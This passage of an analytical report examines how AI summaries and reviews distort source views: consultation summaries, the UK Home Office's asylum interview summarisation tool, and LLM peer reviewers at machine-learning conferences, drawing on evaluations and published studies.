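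*DOCKET* (2026), a benchmark built from such comments, supports paying attention to the full range of contributors. Industry groups wrote mainly about cost, law firms about the agency's legal authority, and unions about safety, and no one group raised every concern. When LLMs wrote comments on the same rules, 60% of their claims were about procedure, compared with 16% of people's claims, and only 0.8% of the LLMs' claims drew on experience. This tested writing comments rather than summarising them, but if models lean the same way when they summarise, they would tend to drop the accounts of personal experience that an agency can't get from its own lawyers.

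Rare views therefore shouldn't get as much space as common ones, but proportional space is too strict when a view contains a reason that could change the decision. A summary can include the short sentence "Five of 5,000 respondents want the school crossing moved first" without exaggerating the support for that view. A policymaker would lose nothing if the summary left out the kombucha opinion. Embeddings don't show which is which, because both opinions are far from their neighbours, so someone has to judge which rare views matter.

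### The model that stood in for the raters

All the gaps in the minority study come from DeliberationJudge's predictions of how participants would have rated the summaries. No participant actually rated one, so the findings depend on a second intermediary.

The researchers had first tried ordinary LLMs as judges, which have known biases of their own. They gave each LLM the same question, opinion and summaries that a human rater had seen and asked it for ratings. They calculated the correlation between its ratings and the person's, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none. No LLM reached 0.4 on any of the four points, and the best averaged only about 0.2 overall.

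DeliberationJudge is a much smaller model, which the researchers trained on 3,600 of the human responses and tested on the other 900. It averaged about 0.48. Its lead over LLMs is smaller when they are shown examples first. With five worked examples, GPT-5 reached 0.42 on representativeness, compared with 0.50 for DeliberationJudge.

A correlation of 0.50 means that the judge's scores account for about a quarter of the variation in people's ratings (0.50² = 0.25). It is hard to say how good that is, because researchers would usually compare it with the agreement between two people. Only the shopkeeper can say whether a summary reflects the shopkeeper's view, so there is no second human rating to compare with each one.

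The judge's weakness seriously limits how far the ranking of LLMs can be trusted. When the five original summarisers were ranked by representativeness, the correlation between the human ranking and the judge's was 0.60. A random ordering of five models would match the human ranking at least that well 17.5% of the time. Small differences in the 18-model table are therefore not a good reason to choose one model over another.

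The minority gaps are averages over many opinions, so the judge's random errors largely cancel out, but a consistent error would remain. DeliberationJudge was trained on typical opinions, and outliers differ from most of those, so it might give low scores to oddly or hesitantly worded opinions even when the summary covers their point. The comparison with random groups can't rule this out, because a random group consists mostly of ordinary opinions. It does show that the gaps are not an accident of group size, but the summaries, the judge or both could be causing them.

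The judge also handles unfamiliar questions poorly, which adds to this concern. When the researchers tested it on two new questions, about phones in schools and flexible working, its rank correlation with people fell from 0.47 to 0.20 on representativeness and from 0.44 to 0.05 on informativeness. The minority study used questions that the judge had trained on, so it was probably more accurate there.

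The existing data could help settle this, because each of the 4,500 raters also wrote an opinion. The researchers could apply their outlier method to those opinions, then compare the ratings that outliers actually gave with everyone else's. If human outliers also felt less well represented, and by a similar amount, the gap would be much more convincing. A stronger test would be to show each summary to the people whose opinions went into it.

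### An effect of order that disappeared

After further analysis, the revised version of the study found no meaningful effect of the order of opinions on the summary. The first version had reported such an effect as a second bias. This would be a serious problem for a consultation, because a comment's influence would depend on its position in the file.

The old result about comment order still circulates. Stanford's web page for *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* carries the original abstract, which mentions the bias, and even the revised paper still lists it as a contribution. Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026), in *Position*, cite the study, which Pei and Pentland co-wrote, as evidence that summaries are sensitive to order. Readers who rely on these accounts could spend effort shuffling comments when the evidence points to a different problem.

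### Combining opinions before writing the text

An LLM that reads thousands of comments and writes a summary makes two decisions at once. It decides what the group as a whole thinks, and it decides how to put that into words. Nobody can inspect the first decision separately. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, propose making it in a separate step, before an LLM writes anything. They tested the idea on film reviews, in three stages:

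1. An LLM reads each review and records whether the critic liked seven aspects of the film: plot, themes, script, performances, visuals, pacing and overall success. It skips any aspect that the critic did not mention.
2. A formula, with no LLM involved, combines the critics' opinions into one verdict on each aspect. It considers every possible set of verdicts and chooses the one with the smallest total disagreement with the critics.
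3. An LLM turns each verdict into a sentence and then joins the sentences into a paragraph.

The formula in the second stage is simple enough to work through. Suppose critic *i* gives the plot a score *c*ᵢ between 0 (bad) and 1 (good), and *n* critics mention it. The total disagreement with each possible verdict is:

"The plot is good": (1 − *c*₁) + (1 − *c*₂) + … + (1 − *c*ₙ)

"The plot is bad": *c*₁ + *c*₂ + … + *c*ₙ

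If 60 critics give the plot 1 and 34 give it 0, "good" has a total of 34 and "bad" has a total of 60, so the formula chooses "good", which has the lower total. The formula adds the totals for the seven aspects together, so the verdict on each aspect depends only on the opinions about that aspect. When critics give yes-or-no opinions, the formula always picks the majority's side, and it produces a mixed verdict only if there is an exact tie.

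This undermines the purpose of the method, which Aghaebe and colleagues present as an alternative to majority voting that preserves disagreement. The method drops the opinions of the 34 critics who disliked the plot before the LLM starts writing, so a film with a 60–34 split gets the same verdict on its plot as one that all 94 critics praised. The final text can still contrast a good plot with poor pacing, but it can't show that critics disagreed about the plot.

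Aghaebe and colleagues tested the method on 914 films, with an average of 94 short reviews each. GPT-4.1 scored the summaries out of 10 on several points, including how many of the important opinions they covered and how clearly they showed disagreement. The researchers mainly compared the method with Fusion-of-N, which gives the LLM all the reviews at once and instructs it to reflect the full range of opinions.

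| Model | Coverage: all reviews at once | Coverage: opinions combined first | Disagreement: all reviews at once | Disagreement: opinions combined first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3B | 1.45 | 6.89 | 1.18 | 6.42 |
| LLaMA 8B | 3.84 | 7.21 | 3.25 | 6.79 |
| Qwen3 4B | 7.09 | 7.03 | 6.68 | 6.63 |
| Qwen3 14B | 7.17 | 7.13 | 6.36 | 6.71 |
| GPT-5 | 7.03 | 6.88 | 6.66 | 5.13 |

The two LLaMA models improved enormously, partly because they often could not do the original task. For one film that Aghaebe and colleagues show in full, both models wrote instructions for programming a summariser instead of a summary. The Qwen models barely changed, and GPT-5 became clearly worse at showing disagreement. Since current models are stronger than any of these, a department using one now has little reason to expect the method to help in this form.

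The high scores for disagreement are also suspicious, because the formula had removed nearly all disagreement about individual aspects. GPT-4.1 may have counted contrasts between aspects, such as strong acting and a weak script, as disagreement. Aghaebe and colleagues read summaries of 50 films themselves and found that combining opinions first improved consistency. But they chose films on which the automatic scores differed sharply, and they were judging their own method.

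Separating the two decisions is still a sound idea, and a small change would repair the second stage. It could pass on the split, such as "60 critics liked the plot and 34 did not", instead of a verdict. An official could check those numbers before an LLM turned them into prose, and could tell whether a minority had been lost in the counting or in the writing. The list of aspects would still be fixed, a weakness it shares with the government tools' lists of themes.

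Other researchers change which opinions the model receives. In *Large Language Models for Token-Efficient and Semantic-Preserving Opinion Summarization* (2026), software sorts opinions by topic, sentiment and emotion, then selects a small, balanced sample for an LLM to summarise. On product reviews, hotel reviews and political posts, this method covered more topics than a random sample did and needed only a tenth to a hundredth as much text as summarising everything. But a balanced sample doesn't show how common each opinion was, so an official would again need the counts alongside the summary.

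Organisers can also select a few of the participants' own comments instead of using a written summary. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) tests ways of choosing them based on which comments the participants approve of. One rule, justified representation, protects groups above a certain size. If organisers choose seven comments and at least a seventh of participants all approve of the same comment, at least one person in that group must approve of a comment on the final list. Two very popular comments can be enough to satisfy this rule, leaving the other five choices unrestricted, so the paper also tests stricter rules.

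The chosen comments are quoted word for word, so a model cannot soften them. But the guarantee does not cover groups smaller than a seventh, so the point made by the five people who mentioned the crossing could still be left out. The best way to include it is probably to give officials a separate list of rare points, or to let those five people correct the draft before anyone decides.

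## AI summaries of asylum interviews in Britain

People who claim asylum in Britain explain in an interview what happened to them, and a Home Office caseworker then decides the claim. Since April 2026, all asylum caseworkers have had an AI tool that summarises the interview. Like the tools that analyse consultations, it shortens people's words for someone else's decision, although a claimant's account reports events rather than preferences. Its errors matter more to the individual because caseworkers decide each claim separately, so mistakes can't average out.

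### How a summary can change an account

The Asylum Case Summarisation tool (ACS) uses a large language model to condense an interview transcript, which can exceed 50 pages, into a short document. Open Rights Group, a British digital rights organisation, reports in *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (2026) that the model is OpenAI's GPT-4o, released in 2024. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) presents ACS as a quick way for caseworkers to get to know a case or return to it after a gap. A separate tool, Asylum Policy Search, finds and summarises official information about the claimant's country.

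Johari (2026), writing for the Refugee Law Initiative, contrasts summarising with searching. A search tool shows the caseworker passages in the claimant's own words, whereas a generative model writes new text that depends on its training and instructions as well as on what the claimant said.

Suppose a claimant says on page 8 of the transcript that police detained him after a protest, "I think in March". On page 41 he adds that an officer came to his sister's house last month and asked where he was. The summary might read "Police detained the claimant after a protest in March." It leaves out the visit, which is the best evidence that he would still be in danger if he went home. It also turns a guess about the date into a firm statement, so if a document later puts the protest in April, the caseworker may see a contradiction where the claimant had only been unsure.

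An omission could also help a claimant, for example if the summary left out a passage that undermined their account. The published figures on ACS give only the number of faulty summaries, so they don't show whether its errors tend to help or harm claimants.

The interview transcript may itself be incomplete. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), the borders inspector's report on decisions made before the rollout, found that some interviewers asked applicants to limit their answers or didn't properly explore important facts. Even a perfect summary of such an interview would omit what the claimant had no chance to say.

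### The 2024 pilot

The Home Office tested ACS in two of its decision-making units, which it chose because they were available.

| | With ACS | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers, May–June 2024 | 60 | 15 |
| Caseworkers, September–October 2024 | 45 | 15 |
| Cases logged in both phases | 334 | 95 |

Caseworkers recorded their own times, and those with ACS reviewed transcripts an average of 23 minutes (32%) faster, which implies about 49 minutes per case instead of 72. These figures probably don't include the time technical specialists spent checking every summary before a caseworker could use it. The specialists removed 9% of the summaries for being inaccurate or missing information, and caseworkers handled those cases in the usual way.

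The Home Office also reported that 23% of surveyed users, or six people, were not fully confident in the summaries. Only 26 of the 60 caseworkers in the first phase answered the survey, and the Home Office discarded the second phase's answers because only six people had replied. Of the 26, 20 said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 11 thought it gave them the right amount of information. Context's *AI will help make 'life-or-death' calls in rammed UK asylum system* (2025) made this last result sound worse by reporting that less than half of caseworkers said ACS gave them "the correct information".

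Ministers say that ACS saves 23 minutes per transcript and that caseworkers still read every document. Illingworth (2026), in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews*, points out that the 23 minutes are time spent reading the transcript, and concludes that ACS saves time only to the extent that caseworkers read the summary instead.

That conclusion may be too strong. Someone who already knows the outline of a case can read the transcript faster, and caseworkers in the pilot said they used the summary as a refresher. In Tuckett's survey, 73% of caseworkers said their unit always or often used an "interview-decide" model, in which the interviewer apparently also decides the claim. For them, a summary might replace a second reading rather than the first. The Home Office could find out by recording how much of each transcript caseworkers open before they decide.

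### Why the pilot found no effect on decisions

The Home Office used Calibre, its system for scoring casework, to review a sample of decisions from both groups. The reviewers upheld a similar proportion in each group, and none of their reasons for rejecting a decision related to ACS. The Home Office concluded that the tool had not affected the quality of decisions.

The pilot could hardly have detected the harm that critics fear most, because specialists had already checked every ACS summary and removed those they considered defective. They now check only a small sample, so most defective summaries will reach a caseworker.

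The sample of decisions was also too small to detect a modest effect. The Home Office did not publish the sample's size, but even if it had covered all 429 logged cases, a gap of about 11 percentage points in the share of satisfactory decisions between the groups of 334 and 95 could have arisen by chance. This assumes that about half of decisions were satisfactory, since routine checks in 2024–25 rated 51% of asylum decisions satisfactory by Tuckett's count. With 50 decisions from each group, a gap of about 20 points could have arisen by chance.

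The evaluation doesn't define a "sustained" decision, so the reviewers may have been judging only whether the outcome was right. Routine checks put the share of wrong outcomes at 7%. On that measure, chance could produce a gap of about six percentage points even with all 429 cases, so the share of wrong outcomes could have almost doubled without the increase being distinguishable from chance.

An effect too small for a pilot of this size to detect could still matter. If 9% of summaries were defective and one in ten of those led to a wrong decision, 0.9% of claims would be wrongly decided, affecting 90 people in every 10,000.

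The Home Office also interviewed 11 caseworkers, none of whom felt that the summary had influenced their decisions. This is weak evidence about omissions, because caseworkers can't know whether a fact they never saw would have made a difference. The evaluation found no significant difference in outcomes for the most common nationality, but it had too few cases to test properly for unequal treatment of other groups.

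### The checks on live summaries

Between April and July 2026, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries from live cases. The results became public through replies to freedom of information requests, which Illingworth and Open Rights Group both analysed.

| Stage | Summaries reviewed | Failed | Failures as a share of all 203 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First review | 203 | 45 | 22% |
| Second review | 56 | 30 | 15% |

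At the first review, 139 summaries passed and 45 failed, which leaves 19 others. A summary goes to a second review if it fails or a checker flags it, and 56 did. If all 45 failures were among those 56, the other 11 must have been flagged, and they probably came from the 19. The figures don't account for the remaining eight.

The two sets of reviewers often disagreed. Only 30 summaries failed the second review, so at least a third of the original 45 failures were not upheld. Specialists therefore seem to find it hard to agree on whether a summary is fit for use. The second reviewers could clear a summary that had wrongly failed, but they would not normally see one that the first reviewers had wrongly passed.

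Checkers score each summary for relevance and give a lower score if key facts are missing, but under the Home Office rule that Illingworth quotes, a low relevance score alone cannot fail a summary. In the earlier example, a summary that left out the officer's visit to the sister's house could be among the 139 that passed. The failure rates may therefore understate how often ACS leaves out something important.

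In the pilot, by contrast, missing information was one of the two stated reasons for removing a summary. Partly for this reason, the pilot's 9% and the later 22% aren't directly comparable, although *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* (2026), from the immigration-law news service EIN, reports that Open Rights Group set them side by side. If the later specialists had used the pilot's criteria, the later rate might have been even higher.

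Other differences could make the increase look larger than it was. The pilot's 9% was the proportion that specialists removed, so the second-stage figure of 15% may be the better comparison. Specialists may have been stricter about accuracy after the rollout. The pilot covered two units, while caseworkers everywhere now use ACS, perhaps for more complicated claims. If the Home Office picked difficult cases for the later checks, the 22% would also exaggerate the problem.

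The two rates therefore don't show that ACS got worse. But by the department's own standards, about one in seven to one in five of the sampled summaries were unfit for use, under a scheme that was lenient about omissions. A stronger model might well do better than GPT-4o, but the Home Office would need to repeat the checks to find out.

The pilot also did not compare ACS summaries with caseworkers' own notes on the same transcripts. Caseworkers miss things too. Tuckett found case files in which relevant facts had been poorly recorded and assessed, from a period when few caseworkers used ACS. Some caseworkers might overlook fewer facts with a mediocre summary than with none, provided they also read the transcript.

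### How much 203 checks can show

Open Rights Group objects that the Home Office checked only 0.3% of summaries. EIN reports that this percentage is based on an estimate of about 70,000 cases in four months. That estimate looks high, since Tuckett found that the number of people waiting for a first decision had fallen below 50,000 in November 2025. A lower total would raise the proportion checked, but it would still be small.

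The proportion of summaries checked hardly affects the precision of the estimated failure rate. A random sample of 203 gives a first-stage rate of 22% with a margin of error of about six percentage points, whether it comes from 20,000 cases or 70,000. The low proportion matters much more for claimants, because checking someone else's summary doesn't correct theirs. If 15% of summaries are unfit, specialists who check 203 will find about 30, while every 10,000 unchecked summaries will contain about 1,500 more.

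The Home Office relies on caseworkers to find bad summaries, which they can report to an inbox. According to Illingworth, the inbox received seven reports in four months. He argues that this reflects how people use inboxes more than how good the summaries are. With failure rates of 15% to 22%, caseworkers must have received far more than seven bad summaries, so they either did not notice most of the faults or did not report them.

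### Why caseworkers may miss an omission

An omission is harder for a caseworker to notice than a false statement, because the summary contains nothing to question. If the summary gives the wrong month for an arrest, the caseworker may notice that the transcript gives a different one. To discover that the summary leaves out the visit to the sister's house, the caseworker has to read as far as page 41, realise that the visit matters and remember that the summary didn't mention it.

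The pilot version did not show where in the transcript each statement came from. The Home Office said the designers had left these references out to keep the tool simple, and some caseworkers said they saved less time without them. References would help a caseworker check the statements in a summary, but would not show what the summary leaves out.

A caseworker who conducted the interview may remember the missing passage, but that safeguard is lost if they leave. Tuckett reports that 42% of caseworkers left in the year or so to May 2025, typically after about 11 months in the job. Those who remain are under pressure to work fast. In his survey, 84% said that senior managers prioritised the quantity of their work, and 2% said quality.

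Norris (2026), the minister then responsible, was asked how the department would keep inaccurate or incomplete summaries away from caseworkers. The written answer to Parliament, *Asylum*, states that caseworkers must read all the evidence and that quality checks cover whether they have considered every document. Alsherif and Deen (2026), in *AI in Asylum Decisions*, a briefing from Open Rights Group and SOAS University of London, object that nobody requires caseworkers to check the summary against its source. Both can be right, because a caseworker can read the whole transcript, as the rules require, after already getting an idea from the summary of which parts matter.

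### The legal dispute

Open Rights Group wants the Home Office to suspend both AI tools and commission an independent audit. The group's *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools by Government* (2026), a joint opinion by barristers, sets out the legal case. The barristers argue that caseworkers must consider all the material facts when deciding whether a claimant has a well-founded fear of persecution, and that ACS, because it writes new text, may filter out a crucial fact before the caseworker considers the claim. They add that the Home Office has not explained how it measured accuracy in the pilot, or whether the faulty summaries contained invented material or ordinary mistakes.

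Secrecy makes errors in the summaries harder to correct. Turley, who succeeded Norris as minister, confirmed in August 2026 that claimants "are not specifically told" about the use of AI in their claims, according to Illingworth. Claimants also can't see the summaries, so the person most likely to notice that the visit to the sister's house is missing has no opportunity to do so. Data protection law gives people a right to have inaccurate personal data corrected, but claimants can't use it on a document they don't know exists.

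Alsherif and Deen report that the Home Office has also refused to publish the prompt it gives the model. The prompt would show what the department considers worth keeping, including whether it instructs the model to preserve a claimant's doubts about a date. They add that the department admitted it had not followed the government's AI Playbook, a guide to using AI in public services, and referred to the pilots in its explanation. The pilots ended before the Playbook appeared in February 2025, but the full rollout of both tools came after it.

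The Home Office says that it completed equality assessments for both tools and that these show it met its legal duty. In another ministerial answer, *Asylum*, Tapp (2026) could not confirm in April whether the department would publish its data protection assessments. Open Rights Group says the department has since released them only in redacted form.

A campaign group commissioned the opinion, which does not have the authority of a court ruling. Its point about disclosure seems strong even if ACS is fairly accurate, because claimants need a way to correct the summaries that are wrong. Some of the group's other arguments are weaker. EIN reports that the group questions the claimed efficiency gains because it found that monthly asylum decisions fell by about 42% after the rollout, compared with the same period in 2025. But the queue had also shrunk and many caseworkers had left, so the fall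 is weak evidence of whether ACS saves time on a given case.

Suspending the tools could also lead caseworkers to use unapproved ones. Without ACS, some might paste transcripts into tools that nobody checks. In Tuckett's survey, 15% of caseworkers said they had used AI tools other than the two approved ones, and inspectors found that some had improperly used ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot in interviews and decision letters.

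The Home Office's central reply is that trained caseworkers decide claims and use AI only to help them navigate interview records and policy information. A spokesperson told WIRED this in October 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). The department also says that it monitors the tools regularly. The central reply answers the charge that a machine decides asylum claims, but the main concern in the opinion is what caseworkers get to read.

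As of late October 2026, the borders inspector had not announced an investigation. Bot Mutiny reports that his office had asked Open Rights Group for more information while choosing next year's topics, but would not confirm which topics it was considering. The office referred WIRED to its earlier finding about Asylum Policy Search, whose "effectiveness and reliability were varied". That finding did not cover ACS, which only six of the 252 caseworkers in the inspector's 2025 survey had used.

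The Home Office has promised to publish updated evaluations. To test what the pilot could not, these would need to include summaries that no specialist had screened first and count a missing key fact as a failure.

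## AI reviews of scientific papers

A review of a scientific paper reports a judgement of how good the work is, so it has no original to check it against, unlike an asylum summary, which can be compared with the interview transcript. Reviewers are supposed to convey their research community's standard of good work, including which claims need more evidence and which shortcuts are normal in the field. An AI reviewer can describe a paper correctly and still distort that standard by weighing faults differently or scoring more generously than the community would.

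Most of the evidence comes from machine-learning conferences, which review full papers and can carry as much prestige as journals.

### How a conference decides and where AI enters

*The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes how the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) reviews papers. Each paper usually gets three or more reviewers, who comment on it and score it from 1 to 10. After the authors reply, an area chair weighs the reviews and writes a meta-review recommending acceptance or rejection. Senior area chairs and programme chairs then make the final decision.

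AI can enter peer review at four points. The first is when reviewers use chatbots themselves, often without disclosing it. Pangram, a company that makes software for detecting AI text, estimated that AI wrote 21% of ICLR 2026's reviews entirely and played some part in over half. Its detector labelled none of the reviews it checked from 2022, before ChatGPT, as fully AI-generated.

A conference can also give reviewers AI feedback on their drafts, as ICLR did in 2025, or add an official AI review, as the AAAI conference did for 2026. Area chairs can use AI to combine the reviews into a meta-review. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) found signs of substantial AI involvement in up to 49% of ICLR 2025's meta-reviews. If AI also wrote some of the reviews, it influences the decision on the paper at two stages.

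### How often human reviewers disagree

Human reviewers often disagree, so an AI review that differs from a human one isn't necessarily distorted. NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, measured this disagreement in 2014 and 2021 by having two committees review the same papers independently. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) describes the first experiment, in which the organisers divided the reviewers at random. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the second and compares the two.

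| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with two decisions | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Papers accepted by one committee that the other rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |

At the 2021 acceptance rate of 22.7%, two committees choosing at random would disagree on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773 = 35.1% of papers. The real committees did better, agreeing to accept 99 papers, compared with about 45 expected by chance. But about half of the papers that one committee accepted were rejected by the other. On 24 papers, the committees reached opposite decisions even though each was unanimous.

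Human decisions are therefore a poor standard for judging an AI reviewer. But much of the disagreement among human reviewers is random, so it doesn't justify systematic drift in a model that reviews thousands of papers.

### Whether AI raises scores

In the first large study of this question, Russo Latona and colleagues used a detector to estimate that at least 15.8% of ICLR 2024 reviews were AI-assisted. These reviews scored papers 0.14 points higher on average than human reviews of the same papers. They then matched papers that had one AI-assisted review with papers that had none but had similar topics and identical other scores. The papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted, or 4.9 points among borderline papers.

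Reviewers had chosen whether to use AI, so the chatbot may not have caused the generous scores. A reviewer short of time might use a chatbot and also avoid giving a harsh score that needs a careful defence.

AI-assisted reviews were more generous than human ones mainly towards weak papers. Sharma and colleagues used one human review of each ICLR paper from 2024 and 2025 to gauge its quality, then compared the remaining reviews. When the first reviewer had scored a paper 3 or lower, AI-assisted reviews scored it about 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human ones did. For strong papers there was almost no difference. When the researchers had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, review papers on its own, it gave nearly all of them a 6 or 7. Scores this similar are of little use to an area chair trying to tell good papers from bad.

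Newer models can score papers generously or harshly depending on their instructions. *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?* (2026) compared five models with human reviewers on 120 ICLR papers. With a standard prompt, all five gave higher scores than people did, by 0.4 to 2.9 points. With a strict prompt, three gave lower scores than people did. The strict prompt lowered the scores from the most generous model, a Gemini model, from 7.7 to 6.5, but its ranking of the papers agreed with the human ranking about equally well under both prompts (correlations of 0.45 and 0.46).

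Those correlations are low, but a comparison with human reviewers suggests that the Gemini model ranked papers roughly as well as one human reviewer would. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment, the two committees' average initial scores correlated at 0.575. If each average came from three independent reviews, a single reviewer's scores would correlate at about 0.42 with the other committee's average. The comparison is rough because the human and Gemini figures come from different conferences and use different types of correlation.

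If every paper got a review from the same model with the same prompt, chairs could correct for generous scores by raising the acceptance threshold. They can't when some papers get a generous AI review, others get a strict one and most get neither, because only the reviewer sees the prompt.

The best-designed test was at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026. *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng et al., 2026) compared a conservative policy, which banned LLMs, with a permissive one, which let reviewers use them to understand papers and polish their own text but not to judge the work. Among 16,877 papers whose authors agreed to either policy, the organisers moved 1,686 at random to the conservative one. The conference accepted 27.0% of these papers and 26.5% of the others, and their average scores were 3.31 and 3.32 on a six-point scale.

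The trial is good evidence that allowing limited AI use had little effect on decisions, but it isn't a comparison of reviews with and without AI. In a sample, Pangram's detector classed 59% of reviews of the moved papers as human-written, compared with 37% for the rest, so the ban changed only about one review in five. The results are compatible with the permissive policy raising average scores by up to about 0.05 points. If that whole increase came from one review in five, AI could still be adding about 0.2 points to each review it was used in. Relative to the scale, that would be a larger effect than the one at ICLR 2024, so the trial doesn't rule out the earlier finding.

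### Whether AI reviewers favour AI-written papers

In a simulation described in *LLM-REVal* (2025), AI reviewers accepted 78% of AI-written papers and 49% of human-written ones. If real reviewing worked this way, authors would have a reason to let a model write their papers.

Sharma and colleagues found no clear evidence of the same preference for AI-assisted papers in real submissions. AI-assisted reviews gave higher scores than other reviews did, by 0.63 points for AI-assisted papers and 0.25 points for other papers. But when the researchers compared reviews of the same paper, this 0.38-point difference shrank to about 0.10, which could be due to chance. It also wasn't statistically significant among papers of similar quality. AI-assisted papers were more common among weak submissions, and AI-assisted reviewers were more lenient to weak submissions in general.

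Both results may be correct, because the simulation tested papers that AI had written and had no human reviewer to adjust the score. The comparison by quality in the real data also included only 333 AI-assisted papers, too few to rule out a modest preference.

### Which faults each kind of reviewer raises

Scores don't show whether a review's criticisms are any good. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), Kim, Yoon and colleagues had 45 scientists rate 2,960 criticisms from human and AI reviews of the same 82 papers in *Nature* and its sister journals. The scientists assessed criticisms of papers in their own fields and picked each paper's best and worst human reviewer.

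| Reviewer | Criticisms that were correct | Correct, significant and well evidenced |
|---|---|---|
| Best human | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best human, but their correct criticisms were more often important. They also did work that people tend to skip, such as reading the authors' code. About a quarter of their criticisms matched nothing in the human reviews, and 82% of those were correct.

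The researchers limited each AI review to five criticisms, while human reviews averaged about nine. They consider this limit a disadvantage for AI, but it may have helped by forcing the AI to leave out the typos and small queries that lower a human reviewer's percentage. Without such a limit, AI reviews can become very long. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found a median of 36 concerns in a GPT review and 11 in a human one.

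The scientists' most frequent complaint was that AI reviewers didn't know what was normal in a field. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for leaving out details that outsiders would need to reproduce the analysis. A specialist replied that researchers at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, keep that material internal and that nobody expects them to publish it.

Studies of machine-learning papers also found that AI and human reviewers emphasised different things. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) covered 300 ICLR submissions and found that models more often criticised missing comparisons with other methods, while people more often raised computing costs. In the ICLR reviews that Abdulhai and colleagues analysed, those written by AI gave less weight than human reviews to clarity and significance, and more to reproducibility, scalability and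 practical use.

Whether such a shift is a distortion depends on whose standard the AI reviewer applies. When it finds a bug in the code, it applies a standard that the community already holds but rarely has time to enforce, which is an improvement. The CERN criticism replaces the community's standard with a general one. Physicists might be better off publishing more, as outsiders could reasonably argue, but a reviewer who treats this as a fault in one paper misreports what the field currently expects. By the specialists' own ratings, AI reviewers mostly applied standards the community already holds. They were weak at judging how much a fault matters, which weighs heavily in a decision to accept or reject.

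### What happened when conferences supplied the AI

AAAI gave one labelled AI review to each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review, for less than $1 per paper. These reviews contained no scores or recommendations and replaced no human reviewers (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026, *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale*). An LLM examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It then merged the findings into one review, criticised its own draft and revised it.

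To test the system, the researchers planted errors in published papers. The full system found 64% of them, compared with 43% for a single prompt. But some errors were lost when the system merged the findings from its stages. The significance stage caught 53% of the errors planted in that category, and the final review reported only 45%.

Authors, reviewers and chairs returned 5,834 survey responses, each about one human or AI review. They rated AI reviews higher than human reviews on six of nine criteria, with the largest lead for spotting technical errors. Respondents thought human reviews dwelt less on minor issues, made fewer technical errors and gave fewer unhelpful suggestions. Overall, 54% of respondents found the AI reviews useful and 20% did not. Among reviewers and chairs, 49% said the AI review had overlooked something a person would probably have caught, and 47% said it had found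 something a person would have struggled to catch. In written comments, the most common complaint was poor judgement of a paper's novelty and significance.

The survey was voluntary, and authors were more enthusiastic than reviewers. Authors may also find it easier to like a review that doesn't score their paper. Only 14% of reviewers and chairs said the AI review had changed their view of the paper, so favourable survey responses don't show that decisions improved.

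*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial at ICLR 2025 in which people still judged the papers, but about half of 44,831 reviews were randomly selected for private AI feedback. The system flagged vague criticism, unprofessional remarks and questions that the paper had already answered. It didn't suggest new criticisms and wasn't given the reviewers' scores. One reviewer had asked how a method performed on Llama, a family of language models. After the feedback pointed to existing results for Llama 2, the reviewer asked about Llama 3 instead.

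Twenty-seven percent of reviewers who received AI feedback updated their reviews, compared with 9% of the control group. Two researchers who didn't know which version was which preferred the revised review in 89 of 100 cases, though the sample included only reviewers who had adopted most of their feedback. Acceptance rates were 32.3% for papers with feedback and 30.8% for those without, a difference that could be due to chance. AI feedback on reviews carries less risk of replacing the community's criteria than the other uses of AI tested so far, because the reviewer has already decided what to say.

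### When many reviews come from the same few models

An area chair can learn from disagreement among reviewers. If one reviewer reports a fatal flaw and two praise the paper, the chair has a reason to read it closely. Chairs also seem to act on disagreement. Sharma and colleagues found that, among papers with the same average score, those with more widely spread scores were less likely to be accepted.

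AI reviewers make the same criticisms as one another more often than human reviewers do. In the *Nature* study, a pair of criticisms from two AI reviewers made the same point 21% of the time, compared with 3% for two human reviewers. Part of that gap arises because the AI reviewers listed fewer criticisms, and shorter lists raise this percentage. Even if two reviewers each made the same four points, only a quarter of the possible pairings would match. Allowing for length, each AI criticism had an estimated 0.9 matches in another AI's review, about three times the 0.3 that each human criticism had in another person's.

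Suppose each reviewer has a 30% chance of noticing a certain flaw. Three independent reviewers have a 66% chance that at least one will notice it. If three reviews come from models that notice exactly the same things, the chance stays at 30%. The chair also sees either three reports of the flaw or none, and can easily mistake the models' agreement for independent confirmation. (AI judges used in training and testing raise the same problem.)

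In the *Nature* study, replacing one human reviewer with an AI hardly reduced the variety of criticisms. Replacing all three would have preserved only 46% of the human criticisms, although the AI reviewers commented on most of the same parts of each paper. Chairs can't easily control how many AI reviews a paper gets when reviewers don't disclose their use of AI. If 21% of reviews are fully AI-generated and each paper is randomly assigned four reviews, about one paper in five will get at least two that are fully AI-generated.

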